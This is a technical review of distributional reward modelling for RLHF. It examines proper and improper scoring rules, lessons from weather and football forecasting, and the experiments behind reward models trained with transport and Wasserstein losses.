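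Some comparison data can't be fit by any set of rewards. A model that reads both responses and outputs p directly avoids that limit. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) trains LLM judges to write p as a number and proves that a Brier-based reward is highest when p is the true share. After reinforcement learning on one label for each of 50,000 prompts, one judge had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the target shares, compared with 0.097 after supervised training on ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts. The raters were simulated by another language model playing random personas, so the experiment shows that the reward works but not that the judge predicts human judgments.

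### Stretching the scale

Suppose everyone gives response A a 3. In one population, half the raters give B a 5 and the other half give it a 2. In another, half give B a 4 and half give it a 1. Half the raters prefer B in both populations, but B's mean rating is 3.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Even a model that predicts every comparison perfectly therefore can't be used to determine which response has the higher mean. This example adapts a proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) that no algorithm can always recover the order of the means from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

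The second population is the first with every 2 relabelled as 1 and every 5 as 4. This relabelling is an increasing function, and applying an increasing function to all of a person's ratings never changes which response that person prefers. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two populations, even with more responses and more raters. The same would be true if each rater's ratings were relabelled with a different increasing function.

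People often prefer one of two responses they would rate 4, so their choices don't show where they draw the line between a 4 and a 5. A common relabelling would be impossible if raters used all five ratings and declared a tie whenever they would rate two responses the same. Economists face a similar problem when studying a single person's choices. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives conditions under which choices between pairs identify someone's order of preference, but shows that the utility function, which puts numbers on the preferences, is harder to identify.

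Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with short, medium and long summaries. A third of users value them at 0, 1 and 4, a third at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries each have a mean value of 1.33, and the medium one has a mean of 1. But if each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, so it gets the highest reward despite having the lowest mean value.

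### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose every rater scores A one point above B, but some raters are stricter than others. The strictest quarter gives B a 1 and A a 2, the next quarter gives them a 2 and a 3, the next a 3 and a 4, and the most lenient quarter a 4 and a 5. Everyone prefers A, although the two rating distributions overlap at 2, 3 and 4.

A model that treats the two scores as independent effectively compares one person's rating of A with another person's rating of B. A wins ten of the 16 equally likely combinations, ties three and loses three. Counting a tie as half a win, the model predicts that 72% prefer A.

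Reporting the true distributions therefore has a log loss of 0.33, while a report that puts all its probability on 5 for A and 4 for B has a loss of zero. The loss is strictly proper for the share of raters who prefer A, but under the independence assumption it is improper for the distributions of ratings. Training would remove all the spread in the reported ratings that comes from differences in severity. A developer who considers severity a quirk of the raters might welcome this, but the model would no longer predict the ratings people give.

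Zhang and colleagues allow for correlation between the two judgments. They describe each response's score by a bell curve and calculate the variance of the difference as σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. Here both variances are 1.25 and the true correlation is 1. With that correlation, the variance of the difference is zero and the prediction is correct. However, they set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. Nobody calls this pair a tie, so their rule would give a correlation of zero and a prediction of 74%.

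### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to detect when people or instructions conflict. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If a rater prefers A, its loss is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The other version applies a softmax to ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that a random draw from A's distribution beats one from B's, with ties counted as half.

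Both versions assume independence, and neither learns the scale of the ratings from comparisons. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the first loss unchanged. The second loss depends only on the order of the ten values, so comparisons cannot show whether the values should be evenly spaced, even though the spacing affects the mean of the reported distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spread-out distributions to stabilise training. This bonus helps determine the spread when the comparisons do not.

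The method did find real conflicts. The researchers trained it on comparisons in which the labeller had looked for either the more helpful or the less harmful response, without telling the model which. In the bell-curve version, differences between responses, rather than the spread within each one, accounted for 0.53 of the variance in scores, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for models trained on one objective alone. Given pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking answers by the lowest percentile of the ten-value report reduced this to 13.4%.

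The reported spread contains useful information, but this experiment had no ratings that could confirm its shape. It is also doubtful that the judgments of the two responses were independent, because each labeller applied the same objective to both. Siththaranjan and colleagues left open when the method recovers the true distribution.

### Quantile reward models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids much of the problem by learning distributions from absolute scores. For each attribute, such as helpfulness, the model predicts a set of evenly spaced quantiles, each trained with the quantile loss that elicits it. A second network takes the prompt and outputs a weight for each attribute. Only these weights are trained on comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry loss on the mean of the combined distribution. The comparisons can therefore change the weight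 of helpfulness but not the shape of its distribution.

The combination step takes the weighted sum of the attributes' medians as the overall median, and does the same for every other quantile. This assumes that the raters who are harshest on one attribute are also the harshest on the others. Suppose that on each of two equally weighted attributes, half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. The model reports that overall scores are split evenly between 1 and 5. But if the raters who dislike one attribute like the other, everyone's overall score is 3.

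RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better response, so it provides little evidence about whether their predicted distributions are right. Dorka's model, which predicts a distribution, scored 91.2, and a similar model with single-number outputs scored 90.8.

### Diffusion Reward Models

The reward model that Wang and colleagues published in *Diffusion Reward Models* in September 2026 makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. During training, it receives a score r₀ mixed with random noise ε,

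r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t shrinks from about 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The model learns to predict ε under squared error. To score a response, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps, and 32 such runs give 32 samples of the score.

When r₀ is a rating, this loss rewards the true distribution. Minimizing squared error trains the model to predict the average noise at each noisy score, and the averages at all noise levels together determine the distribution that the scores came from. But the sampling step can produce ratings that don't follow this distribution. Wang and colleagues' standard setting takes the difference between the model's predictions with and without the response as input, and multiplies it by seven. A factor of one would sample from the learned distribution, but a factor of seven exaggerates whatever sets the response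 apart from the average.

Comparison data contain no r₀, so the comparison-trained version uses invented scores, 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The loss is

L_denoise + 0.5 × [−log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)],

where L_denoise is the squared error on the noise, and r̂_w and r̂_l are the model's noise-free estimates for the preferred and rejected responses. Under the first term alone, the best report puts a response's win rate on 0.5 and the rest on −0.5. A bland response that beats weak answers and loses to strong ones would look just as divisive as one that splits the raters every time.

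Wang and colleagues justify the second term with Jensen's inequality. If Z = σ(r_w − r_l) for scores drawn separately from the two distributions, the model's probability of the observed choice is the average of Z, written E[Z], and its log loss is −log E[Z]. The training term resembles E[−log Z] instead. Because −log is convex,

−log E[Z] ≤ E[−log Z],

so lowering the right side lowers a ceiling on the left. Suppose the gap between the scores is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The left side is then 0.49 and the right side is 0.68. If the gap were always 1, its mean, both sides would be 0.31. In general, −log σ is also convex in the gap, so replacing a spread of gaps with their mean never raises the right side. This holds whichever response the rater chose. The Bradley–Terry term therefore pushes towards certainty even when raters are evenly split, and the spread in the report has to come from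 the invented scores.

Wang and colleagues checked their model's reports against HelpSteer2's individual ratings, released as HelpSteer2-Disagreements, but only for the version trained on ratings. The table compares that version with a baseline that reports the overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower values are better.

| Distance from the raters' histogram | Helpfulness, model | Helpfulness, baseline | Correctness, model | Correctness, baseline |
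|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The model does better on all three distance measures for helpfulness but on only one for correctness. With three to five raters per response, none of these measures is guaranteed to give the true distribution the best score, so the results are weaker evidence than an RPS on the individual ratings would be. The model's helpfulness reports had several separate peaks for 55.5% of the responses whose ratings differed by at least two points and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one, so the peaks are only a rough sign of disagreement.

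### Graded comparisons

Some datasets also record the strength of a preference. In MultiPref, raters choose among five ordered levels: B much better, B slightly better, a tie, A slightly better and A much better. A developer can train a five-way softmax on these ratings of the pair with cross-entropy or the RPS. The model then gets the best expected score by reporting the true share of raters at each level, and this requires no assumptions about noise, independence or distances between levels.

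Adding preference strength to the Bradley–Terry loss changes the model's prediction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions earlier work that weighted pairs by strength or shifted the margin. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer B and 40% strongly prefer A. If a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, the weighted loss is lowest when the model predicts that 67% prefer A. If the developer subtracts a margin of 1 from the reward gap for every pair, a true share of 75% becomes a prediction of 86%. The output is no longer the share of people who prefer A, though weighting may be a sensible way to respect strong feelings.

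Zhang and colleagues used thresholds to connect graded comparisons to ratings. In their bell-curve model, a difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger difference is a significant preference. The thresholds give the scores a unit, which plain comparisons cannot give them, but they don't determine severity. In the earlier example, every rater would say A is slightly better, and would say the same if they all gave B a 2 and A a 3.

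Their experiments are consistent with this. They measured how well each model could tell strongly contested pairs from the rest, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. On MultiPref, the independent bell-curve model scored 0.549, and the version with graded labels and a correlation scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, the same two models scored 0.573 and 0.582, while a classifier trained on the ratings themselves scored 0.648. The classifier was slightly worse at picking the preferred response, getting 65.9% correct compared with 68.4% for the better bell-curve model.

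Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that an even split in anonymous forced choices could come from two stable camps, from people who choose at random or from people who have no preference but must pick one. Letting raters abstain or call a tie reveals those with no preference, and asking the same person twice reveals the stable camps. If two different raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater contradicts their own earlier answer 10% of the time, the stable part of the disagreement is twice the difference between those rates, or 0.8 on a scale where two fixed, equal camps score 1. This calculation assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so raters who remember what they said would make the camps look more stable than they are.

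## What weather and sports forecasters learned about improper scores

Weather forecasters encountered improper scores decades before anyone trained a reward model. In 2005, a group of them had what seemed a good reason to try the loss that machine-learning researchers call Wasserstein-1.

### From playing the system to propriety

A forecaster who knows the scoring system can choose forecasts to improve their score instead of reporting what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and observed that working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than analysing the weather. The Brier score was meant to remove the incentive to hedge.

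In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best by giving rain a 30% chance every time, which scores 0.42. A forecast of 20% scores 0.44, and a forecast of 0% scores 0.60. The US Weather Bureau tried Brier's score for several months on forecasts of rain in six-hour periods. Brier attributed some of the early criticism to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how rarely they could predict rain with confidence.

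Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) trace the concept of a proper score back at least to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Epstein's ranked probability score (RPS) and Murphy's proof that it is strictly proper followed a year later. In those decades, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers thought of a score mainly as a reward to get human experts to state their judgments as probabilities.

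That argument assumes the forecaster wants a good score, but Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, gave one without this assumption. They used a forecast q's own probabilities to calculate the expected scores of q and a rival forecast p. Under an improper score, p's expected score is sometimes better. Someone who fully believed q would then have to call p the better forecast, which makes no sense. This contradiction comes from the scoring formula, so it also affects forecasts from computer models.

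One of the improper scores they examine, which they call "Mean Square Error", is the transport loss with squared distance, computed against a single observation. Its expected value is

(gap between the two means)² + variance of the outcomes + variance of the forecast.

The last term shrinks as the forecast narrows, whatever the truth is. For the split response, an honest report has an expected score of 5.98, while a report that is certain of 3 has an expected score of 3.05.

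### The absolute-difference score of 2005

Weather centres often run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs are called an ensemble, and the share of runs that end in each category, such as cold, normal or warm, serves as the forecast. To judge whether the forecast is any use, meteorologists compute the ranked probability skill score,

1 − (RPS of the forecast) / (RPS of a reference forecast).

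The reference usually gives each category its long-run frequency. A skill of zero means that the forecast is no better than the reference.

This comparison is unfair to small ensembles. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, illustrate this with an ensemble of m random runs, each landing in a category with that category's long-run frequency. The ensemble has no skill, so its skill score should be zero, but the shares of runs in each category scatter around the long-run frequencies. If Qₖ is the long-run share of outcomes at or below category k, the reference forecast has an expected squared gap of Qₖ(1 − Qₖ) at that category, and the scatter adds Qₖ(1 − Qₖ)/m to the ensemble's gap. The ensemble's expected RPS is therefore 1 + 1/m times the reference's, and its skill score is −1/m, or −20% with five runs.

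The meteorologists Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues (2005), in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts*, removed the bias by replacing the squared differences between cumulative distributions with absolute ones, which turns the RPS into Wasserstein-1. For a single outcome, each absolute difference is either the forecast's cumulative probability or one minus it. Both are linear in the forecast, so scatter in the ensemble cancels out on average. But the same linearity means that the best expected score comes from putting all the probability on the median.

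Suppose cold, normal and warm winters are equally common, and a forecaster who knows nothing else predicts "normal" with certainty every year. The forecaster's skill would be −50% under the usual score but +25% under the absolute version.

Müller and colleagues noted that the absolute version is not strictly proper and developed a second remedy. They kept the squared differences but changed the reference to a random ensemble with the same number of runs, so that both sides of the comparison suffer from the same scatter. They found the new reference value by simulation, and Weigel's group later derived a formula for it. The debiased skill is

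1 − RPS / (RPS_ref + D), where D = (1/m) Σ Qₖ(1 − Qₖ).

With three equally common categories and five runs, the original reference value is 0.444 and D is 0.089. The noise ensemble then gets the correct score of zero.

On winter temperature forecasts from a large European weather centre, both new scores gave a more consistent picture than the old one, and neither depended much on ensemble size. The forecasting system was older than the scores, so nobody could have tuned it to exploit the absolute version. An improper score can look sensible in that situation and still be a bad target for training. Nobody trained a model on the score, so there is no evidence here of how overconfident a neural network would become if trained on it.

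Another meteorological score, the linear error in probability space (LEPS), resembles the absolute version. In its basic form, it converts the forecast and observed values into long-run cumulative frequencies and takes the absolute difference. If a forecaster issues probabilities and averages this penalty over them, the result is a transport cost with unequal steps, and the forecaster scores best by putting all the probability on the median. LEPS is therefore a second precedent for the formula, but a weaker one for the mistake, because rewarding the median is legitimate when a forecast names only one value. Rodwell later applied the idea to three weather categories: dry, light precipitation and heavy precipitation.

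### Samples in the forecast and samples in the ratings

In weather forecasting, the forecast was a small sample and the outcome was a single event. A reward model with a softmax reports a distribution without sampling noise, but it learns from a small sample of ratings. Under squared differences, noise in the ratings doesn't move the minimum, so the bias that led Müller's group to try absolute differences doesn't arise. Absolute differences are still improper here, because one winter's weather is like one rating per item. Later, climate researchers who compared a model with several observations at once had to work with small samples of observations, which is the case that k-propriety describes.

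The ensemble problem also arises when a developer estimates the report by sampling, such as by asking an LLM judge for several ratings or drawing scores from a diffusion reward model. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that the ordinary Brier score and RPS then favour overconfidence. If an event has a true probability of 25%, the best expected Brier score comes from sampling it with probability 0 when there are two samples, 17% when there are four and 21% when there are eight. For the split response, five samples from an honest judge would have an expected RPS of 1.125 instead of 0.9375.

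To correct the score, the developer subtracts P̂ₖ(1 − P̂ₖ)/(m − 1) from the squared gap at each threshold, where P̂ₖ is the share of the m samples at or below rating k. The average score then equals the score of the judge's underlying distribution. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, prove a more general version that also covers correlated samples. The correction needs at least two samples, and Ferro proves that no useful score is fair with only one.

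### The football dispute

Many different scores are proper, so forecasters still have to choose among them. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. Forecasters who agree about honesty have argued for years about quality. Much of the argument concerns football, where the three possible results have a natural order.

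Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, conclude that after a home win, a score should penalize probability on an away win more than probability on a draw, because a home team that leads by one goal is one goal away from a draw and two away from defeat. They invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and judged by intuition which forecast was better. Of the scores they tried, only the ranked probability score (RPS) rated their preferred forecast higher in all five matches. The RPS became the convention in sports forecasting. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, still use it, although with two outcomes it is the same as the Brier score.

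Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects the whole test because one result cannot settle which forecast was right. In the first invented match, one forecast gives a home win 100%, the other gives it 90%, and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the 100% forecast. But if 90% was the true probability, the other forecast was better, and the 100% forecast will fail badly as soon as a similar match ends in a draw.

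In the most contentious example, the home team wins a match for which one forecast gave probabilities of (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) for home win, draw and away win, and another gave (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The first forecast gets the better RPS, 0.195 against 0.200, although it gave the actual result less probability. Constantinou and Fenton defend this ranking by arguing that the first forecast would better serve a gambler betting against an away win. Wheatcroft replies that such a gambler should turn the forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of an away win and score those. The same advice suits a developer who mainly wants to know how many people would rate a response 1.

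Wheatcroft's case for the log score also rests partly on intuition, that only the probability of what happened should count. That again judges a forecast by a single result. The simulations are better evidence. In each one, a "perfect" system reports the true probabilities and a rival reports something else, and Wheatcroft counts how often each score ranks the perfect system higher after a given number of matches. With probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds on more than 30,000 English matches, the log score did best. The Brier score came second and the RPS last when the rival was close to the truth, but those two were about level when it was further off.

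The fourth invented match, with forecasts of (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), helps explain the result. Both forecasts give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence for one over the other, and the log score and Brier score rate them equally. The RPS gives the first a better score, by 0.04, because it put more probability on a draw, the result next to a home win. The RPS still picks the right system on average, but irrelevant differences like this add noise, so it needs more matches to do so reliably.

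The design also favored the log score. Comparing total log scores shows which system gave the observed results a higher probability, and a theorem by Neyman and Pearson implies that no other test more reliably tells two systems apart when one of them is exactly right. Real forecasts are never exactly right, and Wheatcroft leaves open which imperfect forecasts to prefer.

### Which errors each score punishes

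*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares how scoring rules rank imperfect forecasts. Suppose the true probability of an event is 90%, and one forecaster says 99% while another says 81%. Both are off by nine percentage points, so their expected Brier scores are the same. Under the log score, the overconfident forecast's expected penalty is 0.144 nats more than that of an honest 90% forecast, nearly five times the cautious forecast's excess of 0.031. The overconfident forecast has the better expected score under a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the observed outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

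Machete proves this for any two equal and opposite errors about a yes-or-no event, provided that the event's probability isn't one half and both forecasts stay strictly between 0 and 1. The RPS behaves like the Brier score here because its excess is a sum of squared cumulative gaps, which stays the same when every gap changes sign. Machete advises choosing a score by the harm each error would do. Water companies that underestimate the chance of a drought may run short of water, so the log score suits them. Exaggerating the risk of extreme inflation could set off panic buying, so the spherical score is a better fit for inflation forecasts.

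There is less evidence from real forecasts. Machete cites a 2011 study in which Boero and colleagues compared UK inflation forecasts. The RPS separated individual forecasters more clearly than a quadratic score that ignores order, which they attributed to the RPS's sensitivity to distance. That result conflicts with Wheatcroft's simulations, but with real forecasts nobody knows the true probabilities, so the clearer separation may not be more accurate.

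Both sides recommend strictly proper scores, so their dispute is no argument for absolute differences. For ratings, it mostly affects how developers compare finished models. The log score is better for exposing an overconfident model, or for finding out which of two models is closer to the truth when there are few held-out ratings.

The RPS has an advantage in RLHF that it lacks in football, because the reward is usually the mean rating and a small excess RPS limits the error in that mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean is 5 minus the sum of the four cumulative probabilities, so its error is at most twice the square root of the excess RPS. An excess of 0.01 keeps the reward within 0.2 points of the true mean. A small excess in cross-entropy also limits the error, so the RPS bound is a reason to report the RPS alongside the log score rather than instead of it.

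## Reward models trained with transport losses, and what their experiments measured

At least two research groups have trained reward models with transport losses, the family that includes the absolute-difference score meteorologists tried in 2005. Both found that the loss improved their results, but they measured which responses or videos came out better. Neither measured how closely the predicted shares matched people's ratings, so their experiments did not test whether the models' reports were honest.

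### Where the targets came from

The practice seems to have begun with the Distributional Preference Reward Model, which Li and colleagues presented in a 2024 workshop paper, *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*. They wanted a reward model that represented the wider population instead of a small group of annotators. Its six categories combine two levels of harm with three of helpfulness: "helpful", "neutral helpful" (adequate but of no great value) and "not helpful".

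Ratings from a large crowd were too expensive, so Li and colleagues used a commercial language model to simulate them. They started with 12,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons, 8,000 about helpfulness and 4,000 about harmlessness. Each comparison records which of two responses a person preferred. The language model divided 100% among the six categories to estimate how a diverse group of people would judge the preferred response. It then did the same for the rejected response, given its first estimate, so that the preferred response would be rated higher.

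Next, the language model played a series of characters, such as a rigorous scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist. Each character picked one category, and a Bayesian update combined these picks with the first estimate. With two responses per comparison, this produced 24,000 target distributions. The only human judgment behind each pair of targets is which response somebody preferred. Such comparisons cannot determine a distribution of ratings, so the shape of every target came from the language model.

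The last step was a targeted form of label smoothing. When a target put 100% on one category, Li and colleagues moved 0.1 percentage points to the next most likely category. They didn't spread it evenly because that would label some harmless responses as harmful. The shift is too small to matter here.

### The case against cross-entropy

The model's transport loss weights each unit of probability moved between two categories by the difference between their rewards. Moving a unit from the best category (reward 1) to the second best (reward 0.5) therefore adds 0.5 to the loss, and moving it to the worst (reward −3) adds 4.

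Li and colleagues defend this choice with an example. Suppose everyone would call a response helpful and harmless. One model moves some probability to "neutral helpful, harmless", and another moves the same amount to "not helpful, harmful". Cross-entropy penalises both models equally because it depends only on the probability left on the correct category. The penalty is 0.105 nats if each model moves 10%, and infinite if each moves everything. The transport losses for moving 10% are 0.05 and 0.40, which better reflect how serious the errors are.

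The example correctly shows how the two losses rank wrong reports, but not which report each loss rewards most. For this target, both losses reward the same report most, the one that puts all the probability on "helpful, harmless".

In an appendix, Li and colleagues extend the argument to any target, but it fails there because cross-entropy penalises the two errors equally only if the target gives equal shares to the two categories that wrongly gain probability. Suppose the true shares are 80% for the best category, 15% for the second best and 5% for the worst. If a model moves five percentage points from the best category to the second best, the excess cross-entropy is 0.008 nats. If it moves them to the worst category instead, the excess is 0.017, because doubling a 5% share is a larger relative error than raising a 15% share to 20%. The complaint is still partly justified, because cross-entropy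 takes no account of how bad the worst category is. But a developer who wants a loss that takes this into account can use the ranked probability score with each threshold weighted by the gap in rewards. In the unanimous example, the penalties are then 0.005 and 0.04, the same ratio as under the transport loss.

### How much the impropriety matters here

Li and colleagues use stated distributions as targets rather than small samples of ratings, so the bias of transport losses matters much less here than it would with three human raters per response.

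Some of the problem remains because a model cannot tell every response apart, and when responses look alike to it, the transport loss favours the median of their targets over the mean. If ten responses look alike, and their targets give "not helpful, harmful" 0% in seven cases and 10% in three, the report with the lowest average loss gives that category 0%. Stated distributions often contain zeros (the sample answer in Li and colleagues' prompt is 80% for one category, 20% for another and 0% for the other four), so rare judgments could easily drop out.

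Li and colleagues list the lack of real crowd data as a limitation and suggest collecting some. If a developer did so with only a handful of raters per response and kept the same loss, the bias would return in full. Li and colleagues also describe entropy-regularised transport in an appendix. It makes the reported distributions too narrow, even with exact targets, unless the developer subtracts the self-costs.

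### Two categories that the loss cannot separate

A more basic fault is that "not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1. Moving probability from one to the other therefore does not change the loss, even with a perfect target and unlimited data.

Suppose half of all people would call a clear guide to picking locks helpful and harmless, and the other half would call it helpful but harmful. A model that reports the second half as "not helpful, harmless" has a transport loss of zero, even though a reader would conclude that half of the public found the guide useless and nobody found it dangerous. Any other division of that 50% between "helpful, harmful" and "not helpful, harmless" would also have a loss of zero. Training pushes the scores of both categories in the same direction, so the model never learns how to divide the probability between them. With cross-entropy,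 an even split would raise the loss 0.35 nats above its minimum, and giving "helpful, harmful" no probability would make the loss infinite.

The fault doesn't change the mean reward, which is 0 for the guide however the model divides the 50%. It therefore doesn't directly affect a language model trained on the mean. But it matters to anyone who wants to know how many people consider a response harmful, which is one of the main reasons to predict a distribution.

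Switching to a kernel score with the same costs would not help, because the cost between these two categories would still be zero, but adding a small multiple of the Brier score would. The combined score would be strictly proper, even with one rating per response, and would still penalise moves between distant rewards more heavily.

### Which responses people chose

To compare losses, Li and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning on different reward models and had judges pick the best response to each prompt. The hardest test used prompts from a safety dataset that they had not used for the reinforcement learning. It compared five versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and three trained with distributional reward models, each using a different loss. The judges were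 people and seven simulated characters. Random picks would give each version 20% of the votes.

| Reward model | Share of human votes | Range over the simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 12.7% to 16.4% |
| Ordinary | 17.0% | 17.8% to 25.5% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 17.8% | 10.8% to 20.4% |
| Distributional, Wasserstein | 21.9% | 15.2% to 22.1% |
| Distributional, transport | 29.7% | 24.6% to 31.3% |

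The transport version did best with every judge. Cross-entropy, the only strictly proper loss tested, did barely better than an ordinary reward model with the human judges and worse with six of the seven simulated ones. This is some evidence for the transport loss if a developer cares only about the finished language model. The human votes are more useful because the simulated judges resemble the characters who helped produce the training targets.

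But a model can win these votes without reporting an accurate distribution. Reinforcement learning used only the mean reward, which the transport loss is well suited to getting right. Its costs are differences in reward, so the error in the mean can never exceed the loss. In the example with true shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, moving five points to the second-best category changes the mean reward by 0.025, and moving them to the worst changes it by 0.20. In both cases, the change equals the transport loss. A model with limited capacity could therefore learn better rewards under this loss while reporting worse distributions. That would explain the votes, although Li and colleagues did not measure the error in the rewards.

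It might also explain why the Wasserstein version did less well. The transport loss on the reward scale is already a Wasserstein-1 distance, so the Wasserstein version presumably used different distances between the categories.

In support, Li and colleagues also prove that ranking responses by mean reward is the same as ranking them by transport distance from an ideal response that everyone would call helpful and harmless. With these rewards the distance is 1 minus the mean, so the theorem holds for any reported distribution, true or false, and gives no reason to prefer one training loss over another. Their extension to higher-order Wasserstein distances is wrong. If everyone puts one response in a category worth −1, its mean is −1 and its Wasserstein-2 distance from the ideal is 2. If 55% of people put another response in the best category and 45% in the worst, its mean is higher, at −0.8,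 but it is farther from the ideal, at 2.68.

### A table scored by the reward model itself

One of the paper's tables lists distributions over the six categories. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the share of "helpful, harmless" judgments rises from 23.5% before reinforcement learning to 28.7% with cross-entropy and 30.0% with transport, while the share in the worst category falls from 3.9% to 1.8% with cross-entropy and 1.7% with transport. These shares are the distributional reward model's own predictions for the new responses, not survey results. Reinforcement learning raises a reward model's scores whether or not that model predicts people's judgments correctly, so the improvement is weak evidence about human opinion.

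A graph of the transport loss during training is the closest thing to a direct measure of error. The loss falls steadily, so the model fitted its targets better over time by that measure. Neither the experiments nor the appendices compare the three losses on how well the reward model predicts distributions for new responses. Even that comparison would have measured agreement with a language model's guesses about people. Testing honesty would require using a strictly proper rule to score the reward model's predictions for responses that many people had rated.

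### A video reward model with a Wasserstein term

In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 8,799 generated videos in which four people rated each video on nine qualities, such as whether the action matches the prompt and whether the motion looks right. Their stated aim was to align a predicted distribution of rewards with the distribution of human preference, but their method removes the disagreement between raters before the ratings reach the reward model.

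They first sorted the videos by agreement. A video passed if all four ratings were identical, or if three were identical and the fourth was one step away. Of the 1,638 videos they analysed, 471 (29%) failed for action and 703 (43%) failed for motion effects. They considered the failed ratings unsuitable for training, so they trained a scoring model on the videos that passed and used its predictions to label those that failed, discarding some outliers.

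If four raters judged a response as divisive as the split one, their ratings would pass this test only about 9% of the time, and a single number from the scoring model would replace them the other 91%. Ratings of the bland response, which everyone would give a 3 or a 4, would also fail by chance about 21% of the time.

The reward model then learned from one label per video by minimising

squared error + λ × Wasserstein distance,

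where λ sets the weight of the second term. The target in the Wasserstein term is a distribution with all its probability on the label. The distance to such a target is zero only when the report is certain of the label too, so the term penalises any spread in the prediction. The loss that was meant to capture the diversity of human preference therefore rewards the model for reporting none.

Keeping the four original ratings as the target would have helped only partly. For the split response, the best report under Wasserstein-1 with four raters is (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.50), which still gives zero probability to two of the five possible ratings.

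Zhai and colleagues tested the Wasserstein term by training the reward model with and without it and checking how often each version ranked pairs of videos correctly:

| Measure | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Action, ties included | 58.98% | 60.61% |
| Action, ties excluded | 81.25% | 83.33% |
| Motion effects, ties included | 68.33% | 71.72% |
| Motion effects, ties excluded | 86.11% | 87.88% |

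All four measures improved, but there were only about 100 test pairs, so each gain amounts to between one and three pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The two versions may also have been tested on different pairs, which would make the two columns hard to compare. Every accuracy in the right-hand column corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 99, or out of 66 without ties, but none in the left-hand column does.

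If the gain is real, it could come simply from a loss that is less sensitive to extreme labels than squared error alone. Once a report has no spread, the Wasserstein term is the absolute difference between the prediction and the label, so the full loss blends squared and absolute error. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the predicted distributions with the four raters' histograms, so their test provides no evidence about whether those distributions were honest.

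Replacing the contested ratings may well have been sensible for ranking, since it raised accuracy with ties included from 58.59% to 60.61% for action and from 65.66% to 71.72% for motion effects, compared with training on all the raw ratings. They also replaced the KL term with a Wasserstein penalty when training the video generator, which raised its average quality score from 68.02 to 69.58. That penalty keeps the generator's videos close to those of a reference model and isn't used to predict ratings.

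### Other uses of transport in reward modelling

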